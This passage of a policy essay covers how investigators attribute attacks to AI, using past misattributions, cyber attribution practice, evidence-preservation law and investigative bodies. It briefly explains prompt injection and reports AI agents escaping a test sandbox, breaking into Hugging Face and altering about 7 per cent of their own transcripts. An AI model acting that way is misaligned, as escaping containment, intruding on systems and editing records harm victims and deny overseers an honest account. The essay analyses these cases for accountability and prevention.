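4. Test what would have happened without AI. Give people with the attacker's skills the same problem and only a search engine, then record how many solve it and how long they take. For a dangerous problem, use a harmless one of similar difficulty.

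5. State a confidence. Say how likely the conclusion is and, separately, how good the evidence for it is.

6. Say what would change it. Name a particular finding, such as a notebook showing that the attacker had the design before he opened the account.

| Level | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental use | The chats contain only answers that an ordinary search would find in minutes | The attack depended on an answer that the attacker could not easily have got elsewhere |
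| Material help | The answer turns up in the attack itself, and the attacker had failed before getting it | He already had the ability, or he never used the answer |
| Execution under human direction | The agent's record of its actions matches the victim's logs, and a person had told it what to attack | The agent was not running when the attack took place, or nobody chose the target or the harm |
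| Action nobody intended | The full instructions contain no request for the harm, and the agent's record shows it picking the target | Someone asked for the harm, or took over the agent and steered it |

Telling the last two levels apart requires a record of every instruction the agent received, including any from strangers. An attacker can hide commands in a web page or email that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A person would then have directed the attack, even though the agent's owner did not intend it.

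Covino and colleagues similarly distinguish the Hugging Face break-in from an earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model escaped its isolated environment because a simulated user had told it to.

### A worked example

Suppose a 24-year-old warehouse worker jams the signals on a commuter railway with a homemade transmitter, and two trains collide. That evening, police find a chatbot on his phone. Before searching the phone, they had estimated a 10 per cent chance that he could not have carried out the attack without AI, or would have needed far longer.

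In 1,000 hypothetical cases like this one, AI mattered in 100, and all 100 of those attackers must have used a chatbot. AI did not matter in the other 900, but 70 per cent of people like the attacker use chatbots anyway, so 630 of those attackers did too. If investigators find that the attacker used a chatbot, the case is one of these 730, and the chance that AI mattered is 100 in 730, or about 14 per cent.

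Then the police get the chat log, which shows that the chatbot told him how to fix a fault in the transmitter. The transmitter they recovered contains that fix, and investigators can't easily find it anywhere else. Suppose a log like this would turn up in half of the 100 cases where AI mattered and in one in twenty of the 630 where it did not. That leaves 50 cases where AI mattered and about 32 where it did not, so the chance that it mattered rises to about 61 per cent.

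The estimate isn't higher because the attacker might have learned the fix from a workmate and asked the chatbot to check it. The police should interview his workmates next.

All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If investigators had started with an estimate of 2 per cent, the same two findings would have raised it to only about 23 per cent. If just 5 per cent of people like the attacker used chatbots, finding one on his phone would have raised the original estimate of 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. Police therefore need to know how common chatbot use is among people of the attacker's age and background before they tell reporters that he used one.

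### Matsumoto, 1994

On the night of 27 June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo parked a converted vehicle beside the house of Kono Yoshiyuki, a machinery salesman in the Japanese city of Matsumoto, and released sarin. His wife collapsed, and his two dogs convulsed. Kono called the emergency services at 11.09 pm, 29 minutes before any other victim did, according to The Japan Times (2014).

The Nagano police decided that Kōno was the culprit because they had found sarin in his pond and chemicals in his house, and the press soon reported this. But the profile *Kōno Yoshiyuki* points out that nobody could have made sarin from those chemicals. The rest of the evidence fitted a victim as well as an attacker, since the person closest to a gas release is likely to be the first to call for help and to have the gas in his pond.

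The police never charged Kono, but he received hate mail for months while his wife lay in a coma. She died in 2008 without regaining consciousness, and the official death toll given in PSIA's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* is now eight.

The Nagano police also had a much better lead. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, the police traced purchases of sarin ingredients to an Aum front company within a month of the attack. On 1 January 1995, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported sarin residue in the soil near an Aum building. Suspicion moved away from Kono only after Aum attacked the Tokyo subway in March.

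If police had dropped Kono as a suspect sooner, they might have raided Aum before March. In *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a police officer insisted that nobody could have foreseen the subway attack, but the interviewer still had doubts.

Many newspapers apologised to Kono, while the Nagano police remained unrepentant. When the police arrested Aum's leader in May 1995, reporters asked Kono for his reaction. He told them to find out exactly what the man had done instead of assuming his guilt.

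### Oklahoma City, 1995

On the evening of the Oklahoma City bombing, CBS News quoted a government source who said the attack had "Middle East terrorism written all over it", according to The 1995 Blog's *Media fail* (2015). The police had put out a bulletin for two men of "Middle Eastern appearance" with dark hair and beards.

Federal agents stopped and questioned Ibrahim Ahmad, a Jordanian American who lived in Oklahoma City, in Chicago as he was flying to visit relatives in Jordan. British officials then questioned him for six hours in London. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that he later sued the government for $1.9 million, complaining that agents had strip-searched and handcuffed him. CNN named him and three other innocent Arab Americans in connection with the bombing.

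In *Jumping to Conclusions in Oklahoma City?*, Fuchs reports an anonymous official's reasons for the suspicion. The bomb resembled those of Islamist terrorists, radicals had threatened revenge for the arrest of a World Trade Center bomber, and some had gathered in Oklahoma City before. These were reasons to investigate, but anyone with a grievance could have used a truck bomb. The attack also took place on the second anniversary of the government's raid on the Branch Davidians, an armed religious group in Waco, Texas. Most news organisations mentioned this, but usually deep in the story.

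The FBI's agent in charge told reporters on 20 April that he had not ruled out any motive. Anonymous officials said they suspected Islamic radicals first, and the press took up that theory. Meanwhile, people were threatening Arab American shopkeepers in Brooklyn and breaking the windows of mosques across the country.

Physical evidence quickly corrected the mistake. An identification number on the truck's axle led the FBI to the shop that had rented out the truck, and by 21 April agents had found McVeigh, who was already in a county jail on other charges. Congress still kept the provisions on foreign terrorists in the act it passed a year later.

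### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 contained the date of the 9/11 attacks and the words "Allah is great". On 26 October, ABC News reported that three separate sources had identified an additive in the anthrax as bentonite, a clay that ABC linked to Iraq's weapons programme. The White House denied this about a minute before the broadcast, and ABC included the denial that night.

On 1 November, ABC's reporter, Brian Ross, told viewers that the White House said further tests had ruled out bentonite. He told Adweek in 2008 that his own sources, current and former government scientists, had also withdrawn the claim, but viewers had not heard this. Ross rejected the idea that his report had helped the case for war with Iraq, pointing out that the White House had denied the bentonite claim from the start.

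The correction's further claim that the anthrax had chemical additives, including silica, did not hold up. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found silicon in the spores' coats, but no evidence that anyone had added it to make them spread more easily.

In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called the scientist Steven Hatfill a "person of interest". Hatfill had almost unrestricted access to the strain of anthrax in the letters while working for the Army in the late 1990s, and he had taken the antibiotic Cipro in 2001. He had also commissioned a study of how an attack by mail might work, according to ProPublica. But he had an infection that Cipro could treat, and biodefence researchers often drew up such attack scenarios for training. The Los Angeles Times found that FBI agents were frustrated by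 their supervisors' obsession with him.

The government agreed in June 2008 to pay Hatfill about $5.8 million, as ABC News' *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million* (2008) reported. Six weeks later, it told his lawyer in writing that he had not been involved. Ashcroft had named him six years earlier, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Officially Exonerated in Anthrax Attacks* (2008).

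By then investigators had settled on Bruce Ivins, who killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. They had found four genetic mutations in the mailed anthrax and tested 947 samples from laboratories around the world for them. Eight samples had all four, and all eight reportedly came from one flask that Ivins kept, according to CIDRAP's *NRC*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Ivins alone had mailed the letters.

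The Justice Department had claimed more than the science could support. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored this possibility. The FBI's instructions to laboratories had also been too vague to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way. The committee had trouble listing the FBI's scientific conclusions because the FBI never gave them in writing and its presentations differed from the Justice Department's public account.

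None of this clears Ivins, and the committee took no view on his guilt. The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, including the unusual hours he spent in the laboratory at night before the mailings. But Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work for the FBI had helped link the spores to Ivins, told reporters she would have voted to acquit him.

A former colleague of Ivins thought he would have needed 30 to 50 weeks of continuous work to grow the spores, but the National Research Council put the possible time at anywhere from two or three days to several months. It also found no basis for saying what skills the attacker needed. Estimates of AI uplift may often be just as vague, because they depend on how long an attacker would have taken without the AI system.

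The anthrax investigation also had a conflict of interest. Because the FBI had no suitable laboratory, it sent the letter addressed to Senator Tom Daschle to the Army laboratory where Ivins worked, and he was among the scientists who examined it. An AI company that analyses its own logs after an attack has a similar conflict of interest, however honest its staff are.

### How governments attribute cyberattacks

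Governments have more practice attributing cyberattacks than attributing anything to AI. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes between finding the machine, finding the person who used it, and deciding who is ultimately responsible, which is partly a legal and political judgement. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but learned whose system it was only several days later.

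*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) examined 164 occasions when the United States, Germany, Australia or Japan publicly tied a cyber operation to another state. The statements always described the operation, but only some mentioned evidence, and just a few gave the government's level of confidence. Governments hold evidence back partly because publishing it can reveal how they got it. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it saw no legal duty to publish evidence, but that statements should, where feasible, include enough evidence for others to check them.

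American intelligence analysts use one scale for probability, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", and another for confidence, which can be low, moderate or high. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* explains that analysts must not combine the two in one sentence, and that neither corresponds to the standard of proof in court. Analysts would call the 61 per cent in the railway example "likely", which covers 55 to 80 per cent, but their confidence in that estimate could still be low if it rested on a single log. Sophos, a security company, warns that even its high-confidence judgements might be wrong.

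Private companies usually attribute cyberattacks before governments do. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack disabled modems belonging to the satellite company Viasat. SentinelLabs, a security firm, blamed Russia in March, but Western governments did so only in May. ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government* attributes the delay to the higher confidence governments need before assigning blame, and officials called Russia's responsibility "almost certain".

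The first companies to comment on an attack can be partly wrong. After a cyberattack on Poland's power grid in December 2025, the security firms ESET and Dragos blamed a group tied to Russian military intelligence. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, disputed this and matched the attackers' infrastructure to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. Governments blamed the FSB in July 2026, according to The Record.

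On 13 July the EU and France accused the FSB of a series of cyberattacks. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) named the unit responsible, listed its French targets by year and announced a technical report by named French agencies. A separate technical report is a good model for findings about AI's role in an attack, because specialists can criticise it without disputing the ministry's accusation.

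*Re-ordering accountability* (2026) counted twenty joint attributions by two or more states between 2015 and 2025. The most common kind was an endorsement by an alliance or regional body. Others included national statements released together, joint technical advisories, and attributions that came with joint action. Rupp and Paulus note that states sometimes support another's finding without making their own assessment, so a long list of signatories may not be independent confirmation. A joint statement about AI should therefore name the signatories that examined the logs.

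The methods for attributing cyberattacks only partly apply to AI-linked attacks. They help identify who operated an AI agent, but they don't show whether a chatbot gave a bomber an ability he lacked. States also name hackers partly to deter them, whereas an AI company needs to know what its model did to fix the fault.

### Who gains from overstating or denying AI's role

After the 2025 Las Vegas explosion, the sheriff called the bomber's use of ChatGPT a game changer, while OpenAI said the information the chatbot gave him was already public. Neither was neutral, because police are criticized less for missing a new kind of threat than an old one, and a company that may face lawsuits wants its product to look irrelevant to the attack.

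Other people may also have reasons to overstate AI's part. A hospital that left its computers unprotected would rather describe an unprecedented AI attack than an ordinary break-in. Security firms sell protection against new threats, and a defendant may hope that blaming a chatbot will shorten his sentence. An AI developer can benefit too, since a report that its model ran most of a hacking campaign advertises the model's abilities. The system's developers and politicians who have promised not to regulate AI are likely to be the most eager to deny its role. None of these motives makes a claim false, but investigators should check it against records that the speaker does not control.

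Vague words help both AI companies and their critics. When 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies for stronger safeguards in December 2026, ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) described a Canadian mass shooting and suicides in two American states as "linked" to AI chats. A company can truthfully deny that its product "caused" a shooting even if the product gave the attacker material help. Readers can't tell from either word what level of AI involvement the evidence supports.

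### Models that leave no company log

The railway example involved a chatbot whose maker keeps records. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company will have a log of what he asked. Investigators have to work from his devices, where they may find the model, saved conversations or files the model produced. If he has destroyed the computer, they may never learn which level of AI involvement applies.

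Finding no record of an attacker in AI companies' accounts can be very weak evidence that AI played no part. In the railway example, 30 per cent of people like the attacker use no chatbot at all. Suppose that the other 70 per cent all have company accounts, and that 30 per cent of attackers whom AI helped would have used a downloaded model instead of a company account. A search of company accounts would then find nothing 30 per cent of the time whether or not AI helped. The suspicion that it did would stay at 10 per cent, even if a company truthfully announced that the attacker had no account.

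Covino and colleagues expect attacks by AI agents to become harder to attribute as open-weight models improve. They propose lasting, verifiable identifiers for agents that interact with critical infrastructure. These would help identify an agent that went wrong while doing authorised work, but an attacker running his own model would leave the identifier off. A power company could refuse any agent without one, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who broke in by a route where identifiers aren't checked.

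### Who should announce it, and when to correct it

No settled rules exist for announcing AI's part in an attack, but the cases above suggest some.

The agency leading the investigation should announce what part AI played, together with a technical body that has examined the evidence itself. An AI company should publish the facts it holds, such as when it banned an account, and let investigators determine how far AI was involved. Ministers should not claim more than the investigators have. Officials should not brief reporters anonymously about suspects, and nobody should publicly call a person a suspect just because they fit a profile.

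The announcement should use a plain verb for what the system did, and avoid "linked to" and "AI-powered". For the railway attack, it might read:

> The attacker used a chatbot, and one of its answers likely gave him an ability he lacked. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one chat log and we have not yet interviewed his workmates. We will withdraw it if we find that he already knew the answer.

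On the first day only the first sentence would be justified, and police could add that most people of his age use chatbots.

Investigators should publish updates on fixed dates even if nothing has changed, because a correction is easier to make when people already expect a statement. Days 14 and 70 would match when the aide revises the forecast. If a finding is wrong, whoever announced it should correct it within a day, as prominently as the original claim, and say which evidence failed. If the finding named an innocent person, the government should clear that person by name in writing. If a legislature is about to vote on a bill that relies on the finding, the correction should reach the bill's sponsors before the vote, even if investigators can't yet say what the right answer is.

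## Preserving the evidence

Investigators can correct a mistaken finding only if they still have the evidence behind it. Preserving evidence means keeping records and systems unaltered so that the cause of an event can be established later. After an AI-linked attack, many of the records will belong to a company that routinely deletes them, and the system will be a product that the company wants to fix at once. In the anthrax investigation, people also destroyed material, twice, before anyone knew that it mattered as evidence.

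### What the anthrax investigation lost

On 9 October 2001, four days after the first victim died, news organisations reported that the anthrax had come from Iowa State University in Ames. The university first had to check whether it still had any, and found more than 100 vials, the oldest from 1928 and some with incomplete or cryptic labels. Guarding them around the clock would have cost $30,000 a month. According to Iowa State Daily's *Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state* (2002), the veterinary dean and two colleagues met on 11 October, telephoned the FBI and two other federal bodies, and had the whole collection in a steam steriliser at half past five that evening.

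The university believed that the FBI had agreed to the destruction. Broad, Johnston and colleagues reported in *Experts See F.B.I. Missteps Hampering Anthrax Inquiry* that the FBI said it had not objected but had never explicitly approved it. The FBI's Omaha office had asked its Miami office, which consulted scientists and replied that the Ames strain was too widespread to be useful as evidence. The FBI may not have understood that the vials held many strains, or that the origins of the Ames strain were unclear.

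The loss probably did little harm. The dean told O'Rourke (2001, *The Ames strain*) that the vials held old cultures, not the Ames strain. In January 2002 the Washington Post traced the strain to a laboratory in Texas, which had posted it in a container labelled with an Ames address. But nobody knew this on 11 October, and it was impossible to test the vials afterwards.

In February 2002 the FBI ordered American laboratories to send it duplicate samples of all their Ames stocks. Bruce Ivins, the scientist the FBI eventually blamed for the letters, was one of the first to respond, but he used home-made test tubes instead of the brand in the instructions. The FBI threw his samples away and told him to try again. He sent new ones in April, and the one he said came from his main flask contained none of the four mutations investigators were looking for.

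The investigation recovered because a second copy of every sample had gone to Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University. In late 2006 the FBI retrieved Keim's copy of the sample Ivins had sent in February from the same flask, and it had all four mutations. The National Research Council thought there was only about a 1 per cent chance that an honestly taken April sample would have failed both rounds of tests. According to CBS News' *FBI Reveals Anthrax Probe Details*, FBI officials later admitted that destroying their own copy of the February sample was a mistake, but they pointed out that the method for tracing the mutations had not existed at the time, which is a good reason to keep evidence that looks useless.

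The committee also thought FBI agents should have collected the samples, because the FBI was asking possible suspects to choose and mail their own. The FBI did not take possession of Ivins's flask until April 2004. An AI company that decides which of its logs to hand over is in much the same position as the laboratories that chose their own samples.

Testing can also spoil evidence. The Army laboratory killed some of the spores from the letter to Senator Daschle with radiation, a method that left their other properties unchanged. The military contractor Battelle, apparently unaware of this, used steam and pressure on its portion and concluded that the powder was more likely to clump and less likely to float than the Army had found. A second test, on irradiated powder, gave results close to the Army's. Battelle could repeat the test because there was more powder, but a company that patches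 its AI model without saving a copy can't go back and test the original version.

### What to keep after an AI-linked attack

| Evidence | What it helps to settle | How it disappears by default |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, and records of what an agent did with its tools | The level of involvement | The user deletes the chat, and the company erases its copy some weeks later |
| Account and payment data | Who was typing, and whether they had other accounts | Closing the account often starts the deletion of its records |
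| The exact model version and its standing instructions | Which system the attacker actually used | The company updates both, often under the same product name |
| Safety-filter scores | Whether the company's software noticed danger, and how much | Staff change the filter, and old scores mean little without the old settings |
| Internal discussion of the account | Who knew what, and when | Workplace chat programs delete messages automatically |
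| The ability to rerun the model | What it would have told somebody else | The company retires the model or fixes it |

In 2025, OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. Some business customers have agreements under which AI companies store nothing, so an attacker who got access through such a customer might leave records only on the customer's own computers.

A preservation request may also need to cover more than one account. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after OpenAI banned her, and a request that named only the banned account would have missed it. Card numbers, phone numbers and device identifiers can connect the two.

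Internal discussion may be the only evidence of why a company did nothing. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI's reviewers wanted to tell the police and that its leaders declined. A court can test that allegation only by reading what the reviewers and leaders wrote to each other in June 2025.

People who save the full chat logs can easily overlook the need to rerun the model. The logs record the model's answers to the attacker, but not whether a curious student would have received the same answers or whether a stricter filter would have blocked them. Testing this requires the model file, the software and settings around it, and sometimes a copy of the websites and tools the model could reach.

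Testing a model also takes repeated runs, since it can answer the same question differently each time. The National Research Council faced a similar problem with Ivins's flask. When the FBI took 30 new samples, none lacked all four mutations. If more than 9.5 per cent of samples from the flask lacked all four, the chance of finding none in 30 would be less than 5 per cent, so the committee took 9.5 per cent as a reasonable upper limit. The same limit applies when investigators ask a model the attacker's question 30 times and never get the dangerous answer. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs, which takes little computing for a chatbot, provided the company still has the model.

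Companies retire models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as it exists, it will keep the files of the models it releases or uses heavily inside the company. This is useful, but the files alone don't record the instructions and filters that surrounded a model on a particular day.

After the Hugging Face break-in, 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 10 August 2026 to request the logs, the name and version of each model, the task and scoring rules that OpenAI had set, and the models' written reasoning (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Press reports had left the members unsure whether two different models were involved or two versions of one. They also asked whether the models had the same safety training as the public versions. If not, the public GPT-5.6 Sol might behave quite differently in a rerun from the one in the test.

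Some of the evidence may never have been recorded. The members asked about reports that OpenAI tested models on a system it did not monitor by default, and that monitoring was off during some earlier tests. Their letter asked OpenAI to release the logs but did not ask it to preserve anything.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the Hugging Face transcripts it examined. Investigators should therefore keep their copies of transcripts where the AI system cannot reach them.

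### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on keeping records, but most of them do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety part in a machine. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out that the company providing the system must keep those logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, if they control the logs. Data protection law can override both periods.

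Keeping chat logs for six months would not always be enough. When the Tumbler Ridge attack took place in February 2026, the chats that had led OpenAI to ban the attacker were more than seven months old.

In 2026 the EU postponed these three articles to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

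The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider of a high-risk system 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks the law on a wide scale. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes without first telling the authorities.

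That ban covers only alterations that the provider makes as part of an investigation, and it may not cover an urgent repair. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission, and the article doesn't require it to save a copy first.

Article 73 probably does not bind anyone yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not on the list of postponed provisions in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the rules that define a high-risk system will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the act will not cover most systems already on sale unless their providers significantly change the design.

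Two other EU rules are already in force. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) noted that providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, the kind behind the leading chatbots, have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to its AI Office. That duty has applied since August 2025. The 2026 amendments, published in the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, also let the AI Office order certain companies to keep all the data it needs to check whether they are complying with the act. Companies that ignore such an order can be fined. This is the closest the act comes to an emergency freeze, but it depends on the AI Office issuing the order in time.

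### The American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires reports of incidents above a certain threshold. A duty to report an incident does not by itself require a developer to keep the logs behind it, and Covino and colleagues say these state laws demand little more than a summary.

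Under a law Congress passed in 1996 after the Oklahoma City bombing, any government agency can require a communications provider to preserve the records it already holds for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. The agency generally needs a warrant to read the messages, but it doesn't need a judge's approval to have them preserved. Police can therefore send the request within an hour of finding a chatbot on a suspect's phone.

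The preservation request cannot recover data the provider has already deleted or require it to record anything new. Congress wrote the law with phone and email companies in mind. A chat log is clearly a record, but a company could argue that a model file or a filter setting isn't.

Civil courts punish the loss of evidence after it happens. In federal cases, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it doesn't and the lost records cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for any harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume the missing records were damaging, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records.

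Those penalties can weaken a company's defence. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, Google turned out to have let many employees' chats be deleted by default after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could assume the missing messages would have been unfavourable to Google, and Google lost. An AI company that leaves automatic deletion running after an attack would be taking the same risk. Deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

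### Why the rules missed the Hugging Face break-in

| Rule | In force on 5 December 2026? | Why it did not help in July |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No | Not in force, and a company's internal hacking test is not on the list of high-risk uses |
| AI Act, Article 73 | On paper, since 2 August 2026 | Began three weeks after the attack, and also covers only high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | It is unclear whether it covered this kind of harm or an unreleased model |
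| AI Office's power to order retention | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Began three weeks after the attack |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Nobody was hurt, and the damage was limited |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | Not in force |
| Police preservation request | Yes | Until 18 July at the earliest, nobody knew that OpenAI had the records |
| Penalties in civil suits | Yes | OpenAI had no reason to expect a lawsuit before it knew that its agents were responsible |

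All three state laws probably set their thresholds too high to cover the break-in. California's law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Another test, which a lawyer might argue the break-in met, covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it also requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

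Article 55 of the EU's AI Act came closest. OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which gives companies five days to report their model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. But the act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, not prototypes or private tests.

A lower threshold would not have solved the whole problem, because nearly all these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI took about a week to notice, and any log it erased during that week would have been gone before those deadlines began. Once OpenAI knew, on 18 or 19 July, it could expect lawsuits, so the civil rules probably required it to keep its records from then on. For earlier records, investigators had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had happened to save.

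### Deleted chats and privacy

The obvious remedy is to make AI companies keep everything. An American court tried something close to this in 2025, when The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers worried that people who had used ChatGPT to read articles without paying would delete the evidence. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep, until further notice, all the output it would otherwise have deleted.

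The order covered people who had no part in the dispute. If someone asked about a medical test or a divorce and then deleted the chat, OpenAI still kept a copy that they could not remove. Large business and education customers were exempt, as were customers whose agreements said OpenAI would store nothing, leaving ordinary users with the least protection. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld it in June. OpenAI said it stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team see it.

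OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, after the two sides reached an agreement, but the chats it had already saved under the order remained. Judge Wang separately ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats from its ordinary records, with identifying details removed. Keeping a chat does not reveal it to anyone, but a litigant, a government or a thief can try to get any chat that has been kept.

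The case for a broad order is stronger after an attack than in a copyright dispute. Deletion is permanent, people who plan violence have a strong reason to delete their records, and investigators may not learn about a second account for days. But investigators of an attack usually have a name, a phone or an account to start from, which the publishers lacked. They can preserve the records of a few dozen accounts and leave everyone else's alone. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records under section 215 is a good reason to insist on narrow orders.

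A second option is to keep suspicious chats for longer than ordinary ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy was to keep a chat for up to two years if its safety software had flagged it, and the safety scores for up to seven. A rule like this would affect far fewer people than the 2025 order did. But it would still cover novelists and worried parents whose chats the software misread, and it would miss an attacker whose questions looked harmless.

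The best balance seems to be long retention for accounts that a company has banned for violence, an immediate freeze on deleting data from named accounts after an attack, and ordinary deletion for everyone else. Investigators should have to justify extending a freeze and to release accounts that prove irrelevant. This would lose some evidence, mostly from attackers nobody had suspected. I would accept that loss, since the alternative is to store every private conversation to preserve evidence about a few attackers.

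### The first three days

Evidence preservation should start as soon as anyone credible reports that the attacker used an AI system, even before investigators have shown that it mattered. In the invented railway attack, police found a chatbot on the attacker's phone that evening, when they thought there was only a 14 per cent chance that AI had made a difference. If they had waited for stronger evidence, they might have lost the chat log that provided it.

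| Hours | Police or lead agency | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Write down the time and put one person in charge of evidence. Seize phones and computers, leave running machines on, and disconnect them from networks. | |
| 1–2 | Ring the company's emergency contact, then send a written preservation request naming the accounts. | Stop all deletion on those accounts. Block them if they are still dangerous, but do not close them. |
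| 2–4 | Send requests to the attacker's email, phone, payment and cloud-computing companies. | Find accounts that share a card, phone number or device, and stop deletion on those too. |
| 4–8 | Ask victims to copy their system logs before they rebuild anything. | Copy the chats, tool records and filter scores to storage that neither the model nor its developers can change. |
| 8–12 | Apply for a warrant to read the accounts. | Save the model, its instructions, its filters and their settings. Tell the authorities before installing any fix. |
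| 12–24 | Send an officer with technical training to watch the copying and record who handles each file. | Tell everyone who dealt with the accounts to keep their messages, and switch off automatic deletion. Check which reporting deadlines apply, starting with California's 24 hours. |
| 24–36 | Agree on an outside keeper, such as a national laboratory. | Give the keeper a second full copy. |
| 36–48 | Compare the company's records with the victims' logs and the seized devices. | Run the saved model on a harmless question from the logs to check that the copy works. |
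| 48–60 | List what is missing and when it disappeared. | Explain each gap in writing. |
| 60–72 | Release accounts that have no connection to the attack. Set a reminder for day 80 to renew the 90-day requests. | Delete the extra copies of released accounts. Send any report due within 72 hours, even if it is incomplete. |

Leaving computers on matters most when the attacker ran a model on their own computer. The conversation may exist only in the computer's working memory, which is erased when the power is cut. The police can't get a copy from an AI company, so they should spend the first hours getting a specialist to the computer.

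The outside keeper would hold a copy of the evidence, as Keim's laboratory did with the anthrax samples. The keeper does not need to analyse anything in the first three days, and should not be able to read the chats without a court's permission. An independent investigation can later work from that copy instead of the company's.

A small police force may have one detective on the case and nobody who understands AI. That detective should complete the steps in the first two rows and leave the rest until help arrives, because a preservation request takes only a few minutes to write and deleted chats may be impossible to recover.

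## Arranging an independent investigation

After the first three days, an outside keeper may hold a full copy of the evidence from an AI-linked attack, but somebody still has to study it and tell legislators what it shows. The AI company understands its system best and has the most to lose from the answer. How far an inquiry is independent of the company depends on five choices:

- who appoints the investigators
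- what they can force people to hand over
- whether they decide who is to blame
- who can change the report
- how soon they publish anything

People make better choices about these before an attack than after one. Congress created the 9/11 Commission more than fourteen months after the attacks.

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil plane crashes in the United States, as well as serious rail, road, pipeline and marine accidents, but has no regulatory power. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Because the board is permanent, its staff can set off within hours of a plane crash.

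NTSB investigators take custody of the wreckage and the flight recorders, and nobody may test them without the board's permission. The board can also subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. An airline therefore can't choose which parts of its plane the investigators examine.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only about 400 staff, so it borrows experts. It invites organisations whose people or products were involved to become "parties", which lend engineers and pilots to teams led by an NTSB investigator. A party may not send lawyers or insurers, and it may not publish findings without permission. It can propose conclusions, but the board decides what goes in the report. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot software, because Tesla had published details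 of the crash while the investigation was under way. Tesla said it had left by choice.

Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned around 2000 that companies facing huge damages claims had reason to steer these inquiries. That is a weakness, but an inquiry that excluded the manufacturer would lose the people who know how the machine works. An AI company facing such claims would have the same incentive, and excluding it would likewise lose the people who know how its models work.

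The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of an accident, not who owes compensation. By law, nobody may use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Courts generally accept individual investigators' factual reports, so the rule protects the board's conclusions more than the facts. The rule gives engineers less reason to fear speaking openly. Victims can still sue and demand the company's documents, and the board can also strongly criticize a company.

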